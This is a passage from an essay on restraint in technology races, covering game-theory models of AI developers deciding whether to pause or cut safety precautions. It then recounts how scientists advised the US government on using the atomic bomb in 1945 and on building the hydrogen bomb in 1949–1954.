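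Restraint is also possible in a prisoner's dilemma, but it requires a response to cheating as well as verification. In Gan's model, a country that catches its rival cheating in time restarts its own programme, and the rival gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. A 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, although a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. The threat to restart is credible because the country that catches the cheating gets 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it waits. A state preserves such a threat when it keeps its test site ready during a pause in nuclear testing.

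Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance tend to expose other military secrets.

People disagree about which game AI developers and their governments are playing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the contest between states as a prisoner's dilemma because each state cares about being ahead and loses security if it pauses alone. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would risk starting a war, losing control of the AI and concentrating power inside the winning state, so a state would not want to race if it were confident that its rival would hold back.

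Both could be right at different levels of risk. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose progress raises the chance of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. While that risk is low compared with the profit from further progress, each firm keeps going whatever the other does. When it is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which lets firms slow down and speed up again, also finds a range of intermediate risk in which racing and holding back are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

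Statements by the firms do not show whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused. A player in an assurance game would say this, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma could say it sincerely too, because it also prefers a general pause to a general race. However, only the player in the assurance game would still choose to pause once the others had stopped.

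### Racing with fewer precautions

A group that decides to race still has to choose how careful to be. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

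A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing its safety level while the others kept theirs.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its precautions slightly, its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cut harms the team only if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the harm balance when s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win and so gives less weight to the risk it creates.

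The following risks of disaster come from putting μ = 3 and e = 1 into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 40% |
| Its own capability only | 15% | 50% |
| Every team's capability | 30% | 54% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk here because a team that learns it is weak cuts precautions to compensate, and a leader cuts them when it learns that a rival is close behind. Extra knowledge and extra teams do not always raise the risk. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut precautions and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. When enmity and the importance of capability are both low, the risk is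 lower if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a newer model in which more laboratories also raise total risk in the calibrated cases.

The result on knowledge is compatible with the case for verification because the two concern different information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong their rivals are, but they cannot learn whether a rival is keeping a promise to stop, because no team can stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms can stop and see each other do so. Fudenberg and Koh find that if detection is very slow, both firms may race until disaster strikes. Faster detection does not always help, though, because when firms are unsure whether their rival is rational, it can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. Inspecting a real AI company would probably reveal both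 its strength and its compliance, and the two kinds of information would have opposite effects.

The race model has other limits, some of which its authors acknowledge. It has only one round, so teams cannot respond to each other over time, and every team feels the same enmity towards every other. Precautions always slow a team down and never help it build a better product. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster hurts all firms equally in the model, so the model does not cover accidents that mainly damage the company responsible. The percentages should not be taken as forecasts, but the incentive to cut precautions when a rival is close is more believable because it doesn't depend on those numbers.

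### How much time one group's hold can buy

When one group holds back a capability while its rivals carry on, the capability reaches the world as soon as any group that has it releases it. One group's restraint can therefore delay release by at most the length of its hold or its lead over the next group able and willing to release, whichever is shorter.

Suppose laboratory A finishes a model on 1 January and withholds it for twelve months. Laboratory B is four months behind and has also promised to withhold its model for a year. Laboratory C is nine months behind and will release at once. C releases the capability on 1 October, so A's restraint has delayed it by nine months. If B breaks its promise and releases as soon as it catches up, the delay is only four months. If A withholds its model for only six months and B keeps its promise, the delay is six months.

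The unilateralist's curse can make such a delay uncertain. If five rivals will catch up within the twelve months, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of releasing, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them will end the delay early.

The rule gives an upper limit on the delay because a theft or a leak can end it sooner. Announcing the delay can also shorten the lead by showing rivals that the technology is possible, as the bombing of Hiroshima showed everyone that an atomic bomb could be built. AI developers take this risk when they announce that they are delaying a model.

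The lead may also last longer than it appears to if the leading group stops developing as well as releasing, because followers learn from the leader and have less to learn as they catch up. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind initially gets 81 per cent of its progress this way and needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has halted. The six and twelve months are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 81 per cent follows from them, so none of these figures is a measurement.

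Gan also finds that the catch-up time shrinks during a pause that both sides observe, because their computing power keeps growing. A follower that starts cheating after one year needs 8.6 months to catch up, while one that starts after two years needs 5.7 months. Inspectors who take ten months to detect cheating would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

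## Scientists' advice on using the atomic bomb, 1945

By 1945 the physicists who had once withheld their own papers were building an atomic bomb for the US Army, and withholding research could no longer prevent it. They could advise the president on whether to use the bomb, but the decision was his. Many had joined the project because they feared a German bomb, but Germany surrendered on 8 May. The first nuclear explosion, a test code-named Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July.

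An official advisory panel of four senior scientists supported using the bomb on Japan. Scientists at the project's laboratory in Chicago opposed a surprise attack and tried to reach Washington with a report, a poll and a petition. The government had largely decided the question before anyone knew for certain that the bomb would work.

| Date in 1945 | Days before or after Trinity | Step |
|---|---|---|
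| 1 June | 45 before | The Interim Committee recommends using the bomb without warning |
| 11 June | 35 before | Chicago scientists finish the Franck Report |
| 16 June | 30 before | The Scientific Panel supports military use |
| 21 June | 25 before | The Interim Committee reaffirms its recommendation |
| 27 June | 19 before | Ralph Bard, a committee member, asks for a warning |
| 4 July | 12 before | Britain consents to use |
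| 12 July | 4 before | Chicago scientists answer a poll |
| 17 July | 1 after | Leo Szilard completes his final petition |
| 25 July | 9 after | The army orders the attack |
| 6 August | 21 after | The United States bombs Hiroshima |
| 17 August | 32 after | The Scientific Panel writes about future weapons |

### The Interim Committee and its panel

Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, set up the Interim Committee in early May with President Truman's approval and chaired it. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, represented Truman. Ralph Bard came from the Navy and William Clayton from the State Department. The other members, Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton, were scientists who had become administrators. For technical advice, the committee appointed a Scientific Panel of four people who had spent years trying to build the bomb. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory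 at Los Alamos, Arthur Compton (Karl's brother) oversaw the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, and the other two members were Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi.

The committee's official remit, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014), covered wartime controls, publicity and post-war policy but did not mention whether to use the bomb. General Groves later said that the committee existed less to give advice than to assure Americans and foreign leaders that the War Department had not made the decision alone. Groves may have been belittling a body he did not control, but Arthur Compton also recalled that using the bomb had seemed "a foregone conclusion" from the beginning.

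The panel joined the committee's meeting on 31 May, where Lawrence suggested that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, the group rejected the idea because the bomb might fail, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and a demonstration would lose the shock of surprise. The next day the committee recommended using the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Stimson told Truman of the recommendation on 6 June.

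The panel gave its written advice ten days later in a two-page memorandum, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), which answered a request to comment on the first use of the weapon. The four scientists recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the bomb before it was used and inviting their suggestions for cooperation. They reported that their colleagues disagreed about using it, and they sided with those who favoured immediate military use to save American lives. "We can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war," they wrote, and they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. They ended by saying that they had no special competence in the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised.

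That disclaimer is hard to reconcile with the advice, since predicting how Japan's leaders would react to a demonstration required political and military judgement. The panel also had little information to go on. Oppenheimer told his security hearing in 1954 that "we didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan", and that the panel's members had believed an invasion was inevitable because they had been told so.

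The choice between a demonstration and an attack left out other ways of ending the war. Three days before the memorandum, the acting secretary of state, Joseph Grew, urged Truman to announce that Japan could keep its emperor. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) includes Grew's paper. Other officials were considering what effect the Soviet Union's entry into the war might have. The panel's task also put the burden of proof on opponents of an attack, because the existing plan would go ahead unless someone could think of a demonstration likely to work.

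On 21 June the committee reaffirmed its recommendation. It also advised Truman to tell Stalin about the bomb at the coming Potsdam conference, but Truman only hinted at it and did not invite cooperation. The government thus followed the panel's advice where it matched existing plans and largely ignored advice that would have changed them.

### The Franck Report

Arthur Compton briefed the Chicago laboratory on the committee's conclusions on 2 June. On 11 June a group of seven, led by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, finished *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They too said they were not authorities on national policy, but they thought they had a duty to speak because they knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind.

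The Franck Report considered what would follow if an international agreement to prevent nuclear war was possible, and if it was not. In the first case, it argued, a surprise attack on Japan might destroy the chance of agreement, because other countries would not trust a nation that had built such a weapon in secret and suddenly used it. The report recommended that the United States instead demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could still use the bomb on Japan later if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

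The Franck Report warned that if international agreement was impossible, an arms race would start "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". In that case, it advised the United States to delay the demonstration as long as possible and build up its stockpile while other countries were still unsure whether a bomb would work.

Both arguments count against a surprise attack, but they support different alternatives. A demonstration for foreign observers would also have shown rivals that the bomb worked, so someone who expected no agreement should have opposed the demonstration as well as the attack. In hindsight, the group's forecast was sounder than its plan. It expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

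Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, and he had to leave it with an assistant. Arthur Compton attached a note complaining that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save and that, unless the bomb was used, the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring. According to a Stanford University timeline, Compton gave copies to the rest of the panel on 14 June, and the panel's memorandum does describe the report's main worry, without naming the report.

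Stimson may never have read the report, but Burr's documents show that George Harrison, his assistant and deputy on the committee, summarised its arguments for him on 26 June. By then both the panel and the committee had rejected them. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the report, remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall" because nobody in Washington ever replied.

### The poll and the petition

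Szilard had gone to the White House earlier, on 25 May, with a letter of introduction from Einstein, and Truman's appointments secretary had sent him to Byrnes, according to the Stanford University timeline. Byrnes refused to pass Szilard's memorandum to the president.

In early July Szilard drafted a petition, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), which asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. It gathered 59 signatures in Chicago, but Szilard rewrote it to win broader support. He and 69 others signed the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

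Meanwhile, Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, polled 150 of its scientists at Arthur Compton's request. He and Compton published the results in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1948.

| Preferred course | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then offer a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
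| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then offer a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Hold a public demonstration but do not use the bomb militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Either side can cite these figures. About 87 per cent accepted full military use if Japan still refused to surrender, but 85 per cent wanted something other than immediate full use. Daniels also left the most popular option vague, since "a military demonstration in Japan" could mean an attack on an isolated base or on a city.

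Compton sent the petition and the poll results to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed the petition to Groves. Groves did not send it to Stimson's office until August, after the army had ordered the attack. An assistant there filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) says Stimson was in Europe with Truman at the time. This seems wrong, because the Truman Library's *The Decision to Drop the Atomic Bomb* lists a cable Stimson sent Truman on 30 July.

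Secrecy also limited support for the petition. Groves allowed people to know only what their own work required, so many employees did not know they were making a bomb and could not object to it. At Oak Ridge, where the project enriched uranium, military authorities stopped the petition on the grounds that it implied a usable weapon existed. Edward Teller meant to circulate it at Los Alamos. He later said that Oppenheimer, who had signed the panel's advice to use the bomb only a few weeks earlier, talked him out of it by arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure.

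The petition was secret, so its signers could not appeal to the public, as AI company staff have since done in open letters. They also took a personal risk. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* reproduces a letter in which Groves asked Churchill's science adviser for information to use against Szilard. Officials later drew up lists that marked each signer "Important" or "Not Important". Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, thinks they used these lists to retaliate.

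### After Germany's defeat

Joseph Rotblat, who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, learned late in 1944 that Germany had given up on a bomb, and he left that December. He described his decision in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1985. Security officers had a file accusing him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going. He never went back to weapons work, but his restraint limited nobody else, and his promise of silence kept his departure from prompting others to reconsider.

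Rotblat recalled that colleagues most often stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and planned to join the debate about its use afterwards. Some thought it would save American lives, and others feared for their careers. Anyone who waited for the Trinity test before speaking had only nine days until the army issued the order to use the bomb.

Groves had never seen Germany as the project's main purpose, and he told Truman on 25 April that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". The air force had chosen a base in the Pacific in February, and officers and scientists had begun selecting target cities in the spring. Franck's group also had to answer the argument that Congress would expect a return on the money already spent. They replied that the United States held large stocks of poison gas without using them.

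The Trinity test did not reopen the question of whether to use the bomb. Stimson (1947), in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, acknowledged that nobody could be certain of success until a bomb had exploded. Yet when the Interim Committee (1945) met on 19 July, three days after the test, its members heard the cables about it, agreed to send Oppenheimer congratulations and spent most of the meeting on a bill to regulate atomic energy. The minutes record no discussion of whether to use the bomb. On 25 July, the Office of the Chief of Staff's *Memo for General Carl Spaatz* (1945) ordered the use of the first bomb, and of any others as soon as they were ready.

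Britain was the only party outside the American government that could formally have blocked the bomb's use. Under a wartime agreement, later published by the State Department, neither country could use the bomb against a third country without the other's consent. By the time Britain consented on 4 July, the Interim Committee had already recommended abolishing the requirement.

### Would better access have changed the decision?

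The petition failed only partly because officials kept the scientists' arguments from the people who mattered. Most of its arguments reached someone senior by another route. Lawrence proposed a demonstration to the whole committee, and Szilard put his case to Byrnes in person. General Marshall, the army's chief of staff, warned on 29 May of the "opprobrium" that ill-considered use might bring.

Ralph Bard had better access than any of the Chicago scientists. In his *Memorandum on the Use of S-1 Bomb* (Bard, 1945), he asked that Japan be warned two or three days before the attack. He also suggested that American emissaries meet Japanese representatives on the Chinese coast, tell them about the bomb and Russia's position, and offer whatever assurances Truman was willing to give about the emperor. Harrison forwarded the memorandum to Stimson the next day, and the plan did not change. The historian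 Gar Alperovitz cites evidence that Bard also raised the matter with Truman, who replied that he had already considered a warning. But Burr notes that Bard later denied meeting Truman about it and that the White House appointment logs support him.

Access to the president did affect the choice of city. Stimson wanted Kyoto off the target list because of its history and culture, and Truman backed him against the military's preference. But Stimson was the secretary of war, not a scientific adviser, and he was asking for a different target rather than no attack.

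How much the petition could have achieved also depends on whether Truman made a real decision. Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue that he chose between forms of diplomacy and warfare, in which case a written protest might have had some influence. Barton Bernstein thinks Truman never questioned the assumption that he would use the bomb, and Robert Norris describes his decision as one "not to override previous plans". If they are right, Szilard would have had to persuade Truman to reopen a matter that his advisers considered settled.

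Appointing a different panel might have made more difference than delivering the scientists' message sooner. If Stimson had chosen members who shared the majority view in the Chicago poll, they could have used the 31 May meeting to argue for a warning or a demonstration before the committee made its recommendation. The committee could still have rejected their advice, as it rejected Lawrence's suggestion.

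### The case for the panel's advice

One defense of the panel is that a demonstration carried practical risks. Groves expected one uranium bomb by about 1 August and a plutonium bomb later that month, so a demonstration would have used one of very few weapons. A failure in front of observers might have encouraged Japan to fight on.

Later events also support the panel's doubt that a demonstration would end the war. Japan's foreign minister rejected unconditional surrender in a cable that American codebreakers read in mid-July. Japan did not surrender immediately after the destruction of Hiroshima, so an explosion in a desert seems unlikely to have been more persuasive. Franck's own group doubted that even an attack with the first bombs would break Japan's will to resist. The group wanted a demonstration mainly to make a post-war agreement possible, while the panel considered whether one would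 end the war.

The panel also thought that using the bomb might improve the prospects for peace. Its members agreed with colleagues who cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. A demonstration would not necessarily have prevented an arms race, since the Soviet programme was already under way.

But the panel's broader claim, that there was no acceptable alternative to military use, is much weaker. It depended on whether Japan would have surrendered if the Allies had guaranteed the emperor's position, or once the Soviet Union had declared war, and the panel was not in a position to know either. Historians still disagree about both. Alperovitz thinks the two together would have been enough, while Herbert Bix thinks a guarantee alone would probably have failed.

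### The letter of 17 August

After the war the same four scientists were much less reluctant to give political advice. The committee had asked them for a detailed programme of future research. In *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), they told Stimson that more work would produce far more effective weapons, perhaps including a "super bomb", and that they knew of no adequate military defence. They could not promise that the United States would stay ahead, or that staying ahead would protect it. They concluded that the nation's safety could rest only on "making future wars impossible", and urgently recommended whatever international arrangements this required.

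Oppenheimer delivered the letter in Washington, so this time the scientists had access to officials. But Byrnes, now secretary of state, had Harrison tell Oppenheimer that an international agreement was not practical for the time being and that the scientists should continue their work at full force. Four years later, Oppenheimer chaired the committee that advised against building the super bomb.

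## Scientists' advice against the hydrogen bomb, 1949–1954

In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee, a permanent US government panel that Oppenheimer chaired, recommended against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Three months later President Truman ordered the work to go ahead, and the United States tested the first full-scale device on 1 November 1952.

Several members of the committee had previously supported the weapon. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) traces how often the leading physicists changed their minds about it. In September 1945 the four scientists of the wartime panel opposed developing it, because they would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory that caused such human suffering. Hopes for international control of atomic energy collapsed at the end of 1946, and by early 1947 Fermi was urging work on the bomb again, with Oppenheimer's reluctant support.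 But according to Teller, only three senior physicists worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for about eleven months in all.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about three years earlier than planners at Los Alamos had assumed. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), called for "a quantum jump", meaning an effort comparable to the one that had produced the first atomic bomb. The AEC, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its advisers for their advice.

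### The committee and its task

Congress had created the committee in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Its job was to give the AEC scientific and technical advice, as Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, explains in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975). The president appointed its nine members, all of whom had led major wartime projects. They could not stop a programme, but they had better access than the wartime panel, including briefings from the commissioners, the State Department and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

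The AEC asked the committee questions that went well beyond physics, including whether the United States would use a "super" if it had one, and whether one would be worth two, five or fifty existing bombs. The members could hardly have answered the first question without considering what the weapon would do to people, though Strauss later criticised them for bringing morality into their answer.

Eight members met in Washington at the end of October. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of the country putting a huge effort into the bomb but couldn't conclude that it shouldn't.

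Some of the others were not opposed when they arrived. On 21 October Oppenheimer had written that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". On the Saturday of the meeting, Fermi thought that the United States had to explore it, and the physicist Isidor Rabi agreed. By Sunday everyone present opposed an all-out programme. James Conant, the president of Harvard, had opposed it from the start, and David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, thought that without Conant the committee might well have endorsed the bomb. The eight signatories therefore did not all reach their judgements independently.

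### The report of 30 October

In the part of its report on which all eight agreed, the General Advisory Committee (1949) requested more atomic weapons and assessed the hydrogen bomb. It estimated that "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years. None of the eight endorsed a high-priority programme, and all hoped the world could avoid the weapon. They also wanted the government to declassify enough about the weapon for the president to explain his policy to the public.

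The scientists disagreed about what the United States should promise. Conant, Oppenheimer and four others signed a majority annex that called for an unconditional commitment not to build the bomb. "We believe a super bomb should never be produced," they wrote. They expected that the country could set an example by holding back and put some limit on how destructive war might become.

In a separate annex, Fermi and Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light." They asked Truman to tell the world that starting to develop it was wrong and, at the same time, to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it. The main report describes this minority position as conditional on the Soviet response, but Fermi and Rabi did not say what the United States should do if the Soviet Union refused to join the pledge.

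Their pledge did not need inspectors, because a country developing the bomb would have to test it. The committee had found that nobody could be confident of a design without a full-scale test, and Fermi and Rabi thought that other countries could probably detect such a test from a distance. If a country cheated, the United States could still retaliate with atomic bombs.

### Technical, strategic and moral arguments

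The technical case against the super was that it might not work and would be a poor use of resources even if it did. Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech and a committee member, set out the numbers in December. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb destroys only about 100 times the area. For any realistic target, he thought, thirty atomic bombs would probably do as well as one super. Each super would use materials and reactor time that could have produced eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he estimated that the super would be only two or three times cheaper for each square mile destroyed.

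This argument applied to the designs of 1949, and a better design could overturn it. York defends the committee against the charge that its members exaggerated the difficulties to support a moral objection. Their forecast had allowed five years for a successful test, and the first came after three, which supports his defense.

The majority thought it far from certain that the Soviet Union would produce a super within a decade, but they did not assume that it would refrain from building one. They argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union ever used a super, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its stockpile of atomic bombs. DuBridge added that a bomb too large for an aircraft could be delivered by ship, which would favour the Soviet Union because it had far fewer important port cities than the United States.

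Supporters of the bomb thought this underrated the effect of a Soviet monopoly. Teller had warned before the meeting that if the Soviet Union demonstrated a super first, "our situation will be hopeless". The Joint Chiefs called that prospect "intolerable" and valued the bomb as a deterrent. But Robert LeBaron, who headed the Pentagon's liaison committee with the AEC, admitted in November that military analysts had not yet thought deeply about what the super would add to existing bombs.

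The committee argued that the super was morally different in kind from an atomic bomb. Its power had no upper limit, and no military target was large enough to require it, so using it would kill a vast number of civilians. Both annexes compared this to genocide. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's joint committee on atomic energy, disagreed, telling Truman that there was no moral difference between destroying 1,000 square miles with one super and destroying them with 143 atomic bombs. DuBridge did not claim that atomic bombs were moral, but he asked why the country should make its moral position worse if it was already bad.

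McMahon had found a real difficulty, since the committee was also asking for more atomic bombs in the same report. Its answer to him depended on a technical forecast. The members knew that smaller hydrogen bombs were possible but saw "no chance" that they would be an economical alternative to atomic bombs, so they judged only the city-destroying kind. The forecast was wrong, and most warheads in today's large arsenals are thermonuclear, with yields well below a megaton (the equivalent of a million tons of TNT).

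### How Truman overruled the advice

The AEC commissioners usually decided for themselves whether to develop a new weapon, but they referred the decision on the hydrogen bomb to the president. Lilienthal (1949) sent him their views in November in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*. The five commissioners split three to two on whether to develop the bomb, though they all agreed that it had a better than even chance of working, that the Soviet Union could probably build one about as quickly as the United States, and that American monitors would be able to detect the first Soviet test.

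Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth advised against developing the bomb "at this time". Smyth wanted an early review, because a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted the government to approach Moscow secretly about international control and to build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed.

Strauss also asked Smyth in writing whether the Soviet Union was capable of building a super and whether it might try. Smyth answered yes to both. Asked whether the United States could in that case accept not having one, he wrote "I don't know" and asked in turn whether the country could accept the international situation for which it was partly responsible.

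Supporters of the bomb had started lobbying before the committee met. On 10 October the Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez told McMahon that the Soviet Union might be ahead. After the meeting the committee's members went home, which Rabi later regretted, while Strauss, Teller, Lawrence and McMahon worked to reverse the advice. Rabi complained that the scientists among them had defied the rules, but those scientists had no official channel, and Oppenheimer was lobbying too. He put his case to the secretary of state, Dean Acheson. Acheson afterwards asked an associate how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. Oppenheimer then gave up his plan to appeal directly to Truman.

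The debate was secret until 18 November, when the *Washington Post* reported that a senator had let it slip on television. Truman responded by forbidding government employees and scientific advisers to discuss the bomb in public. Lawmakers and scientists outside the government could still campaign openly for the bomb, and several did.

Truman asked Acheson, Lilienthal and the secretary of defense, Louis Johnson, to advise him. Before they had finished, he read a paper of 13 January from the Joint Chiefs and said that it "made a lot of sense". By the end of the month Smyth and Pike were wavering. On 31 January 1950 the three advisers recommended going ahead at least as far as a test, and Truman approved this in a seven-minute meeting. According to Time's *The H-Bomb Delay*, Lilienthal voted against, but Galison and Bernstein, drawing on his diary and the official report, conclude that he reluctantly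 joined the others.

He took the news to the General Advisory Committee that afternoon and compared the mood to a funeral party. Truman had overruled the members and had also kept the subject secret. Several of them thought that an open debate might have led to a different decision, and polls give that view some support. The public approved of Truman's decision by 73 to 18 per cent, but by March, 68 per cent wanted the government to seek international control before proceeding. Most people also expected such an attempt to fail. Galison and Bernstein think that Truman's own inclinations, his worries about Congress and his trust in Acheson made his decision virtually inevitable.

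A day later Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer doubted that Fuchs could have passed on much about the super, because almost nothing useful had been known when Fuchs left. On 10 March, partly because of the case, Truman secretly ordered preparations to produce the bomb, although nobody yet knew how to make it work.

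Truman had overruled the committee almost three years before anyone demonstrated the weapon. After that, the only remaining restraint was individual scientists' refusal to work on it.

### A workable design

Hans Bethe was the most important of those who refused. He had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, and Teller tried to recruit him in October 1949. After a long talk with Victor Weisskopf, Bethe decided that the world after a war with hydrogen bombs would not be worth preserving, even if the United States won. In February 1950 he told Los Alamos that developing the weapon was "morally wrong and unwise", but said he might reconsider if war broke out.

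War began in Korea that June, and Bethe reluctantly agreed to advise the project. He still hoped the bomb would prove impossible, and for a time this looked likely. Calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested that the existing design would fail. By the end of the year, the General Advisory Committee was complaining that the super was taking effort away from improving atomic bombs.

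Teller and Ulam found a much more promising approach early in 1951. That June, Oppenheimer hosted a meeting in Princeton where, by Teller's own account, he warmly supported the approach. Bethe then joined the effort. He had always said he would work on the bomb if the Soviet Union might get it first, and he thought that, with a practical design, the two countries were now really in a race. Fermi had begun helping soon after Truman's decision, and Rabi became a consultant. The physicist Richard Feynman declined to take part. Conant remained opposed, and in June 1952 he wrote in his diary that atomic weapons were "a bad business now threatening to become really bad".

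The new design removed the objection that the bomb would not work or would cost too much. The moral objection was as strong as before, since the weapon's explosive power still had no upper limit. Scientists who had raised both objections had not needed to say which one they would rely on if the other failed. Views also changed well before any demonstration. A design on paper was enough for Bethe, because he assumed that Soviet physicists could find it too.

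At his security hearing in 1954, Oppenheimer said that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and you argue about what to do with it "only after you have had your technical success". He said this was how it had been with the atomic bomb. He was answering the charge that he had gone on obstructing the hydrogen bomb after Truman approved it, so he had good reason to stress how readily he had accepted the new design. The remark is often taken as a confession about how scientists behave in general, but it is incomplete as an account of his own conduct, because he had tried to stop the test in 1952.

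### The attempt to postpone the first test

Acheson set up a panel of consultants on disarmament in the spring of 1952. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list its members as Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush, Allen Dulles of the CIA, John Dickey of Dartmouth College and Joseph Johnson of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The panel tried to prevent the first full-scale test of a hydrogen bomb, planned for that autumn, and to bar all such tests. Its members argued that nobody could develop the weapon without testing it, and that the United States and the Soviet Union might still agree to ban it if neither had tested one.

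This was close to what Fermi and Rabi had proposed, but the panel found no support in Washington. Acheson and the military wanted the bomb, and even Smyth was now considering how the government might exploit the test for psychological effect. Truman wanted a much shorter delay, until after the presidential election on 4 November. AEC advisers concluded that even that delay would be too wasteful, and the test went ahead three days before the vote. The device released about as much energy as ten million tons of TNT.

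A larger test in March 1954 dropped radioactive fallout on Japanese fishermen, one of whom died, and set off protests around the world. The majority annex had warned about the radioactivity and the effect on opinion abroad. President Eisenhower complained in May that the world would go on thinking "we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and considered seeking a pause in testing. He gave up the idea in June, after Strauss, the Joint Chiefs and the secretary of defense opposed it.

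### The security hearing

Supporters of the bomb had been trying to remove Oppenheimer since at least 1952. That spring Harold Urey, who had discovered the heavy form of hydrogen, and three other chemists wrote to Truman to oppose reappointing Oppenheimer. Teller told the FBI that he hoped Oppenheimer would lose all his advisory posts, though he did not think him disloyal. The terms of Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge ended that summer, and Truman reappointed none of them.

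In November 1953 William Borden, a former aide to McMahon, accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet spy, partly because Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb. Strauss was by then chairman of the AEC. At a hearing in the spring of 1954, a board examined Oppenheimer's left-wing past, his reasons for opposing the bomb, and whether he had kept resisting it after Truman's decision. All eight hostile witnesses had favoured the bomb in 1949. Teller testified that he would rather see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understood better, and therefore trust more". He also claimed that with Oppenheimer's moral support in 1945 the country could have had the hydrogen bomb about four years earlier.

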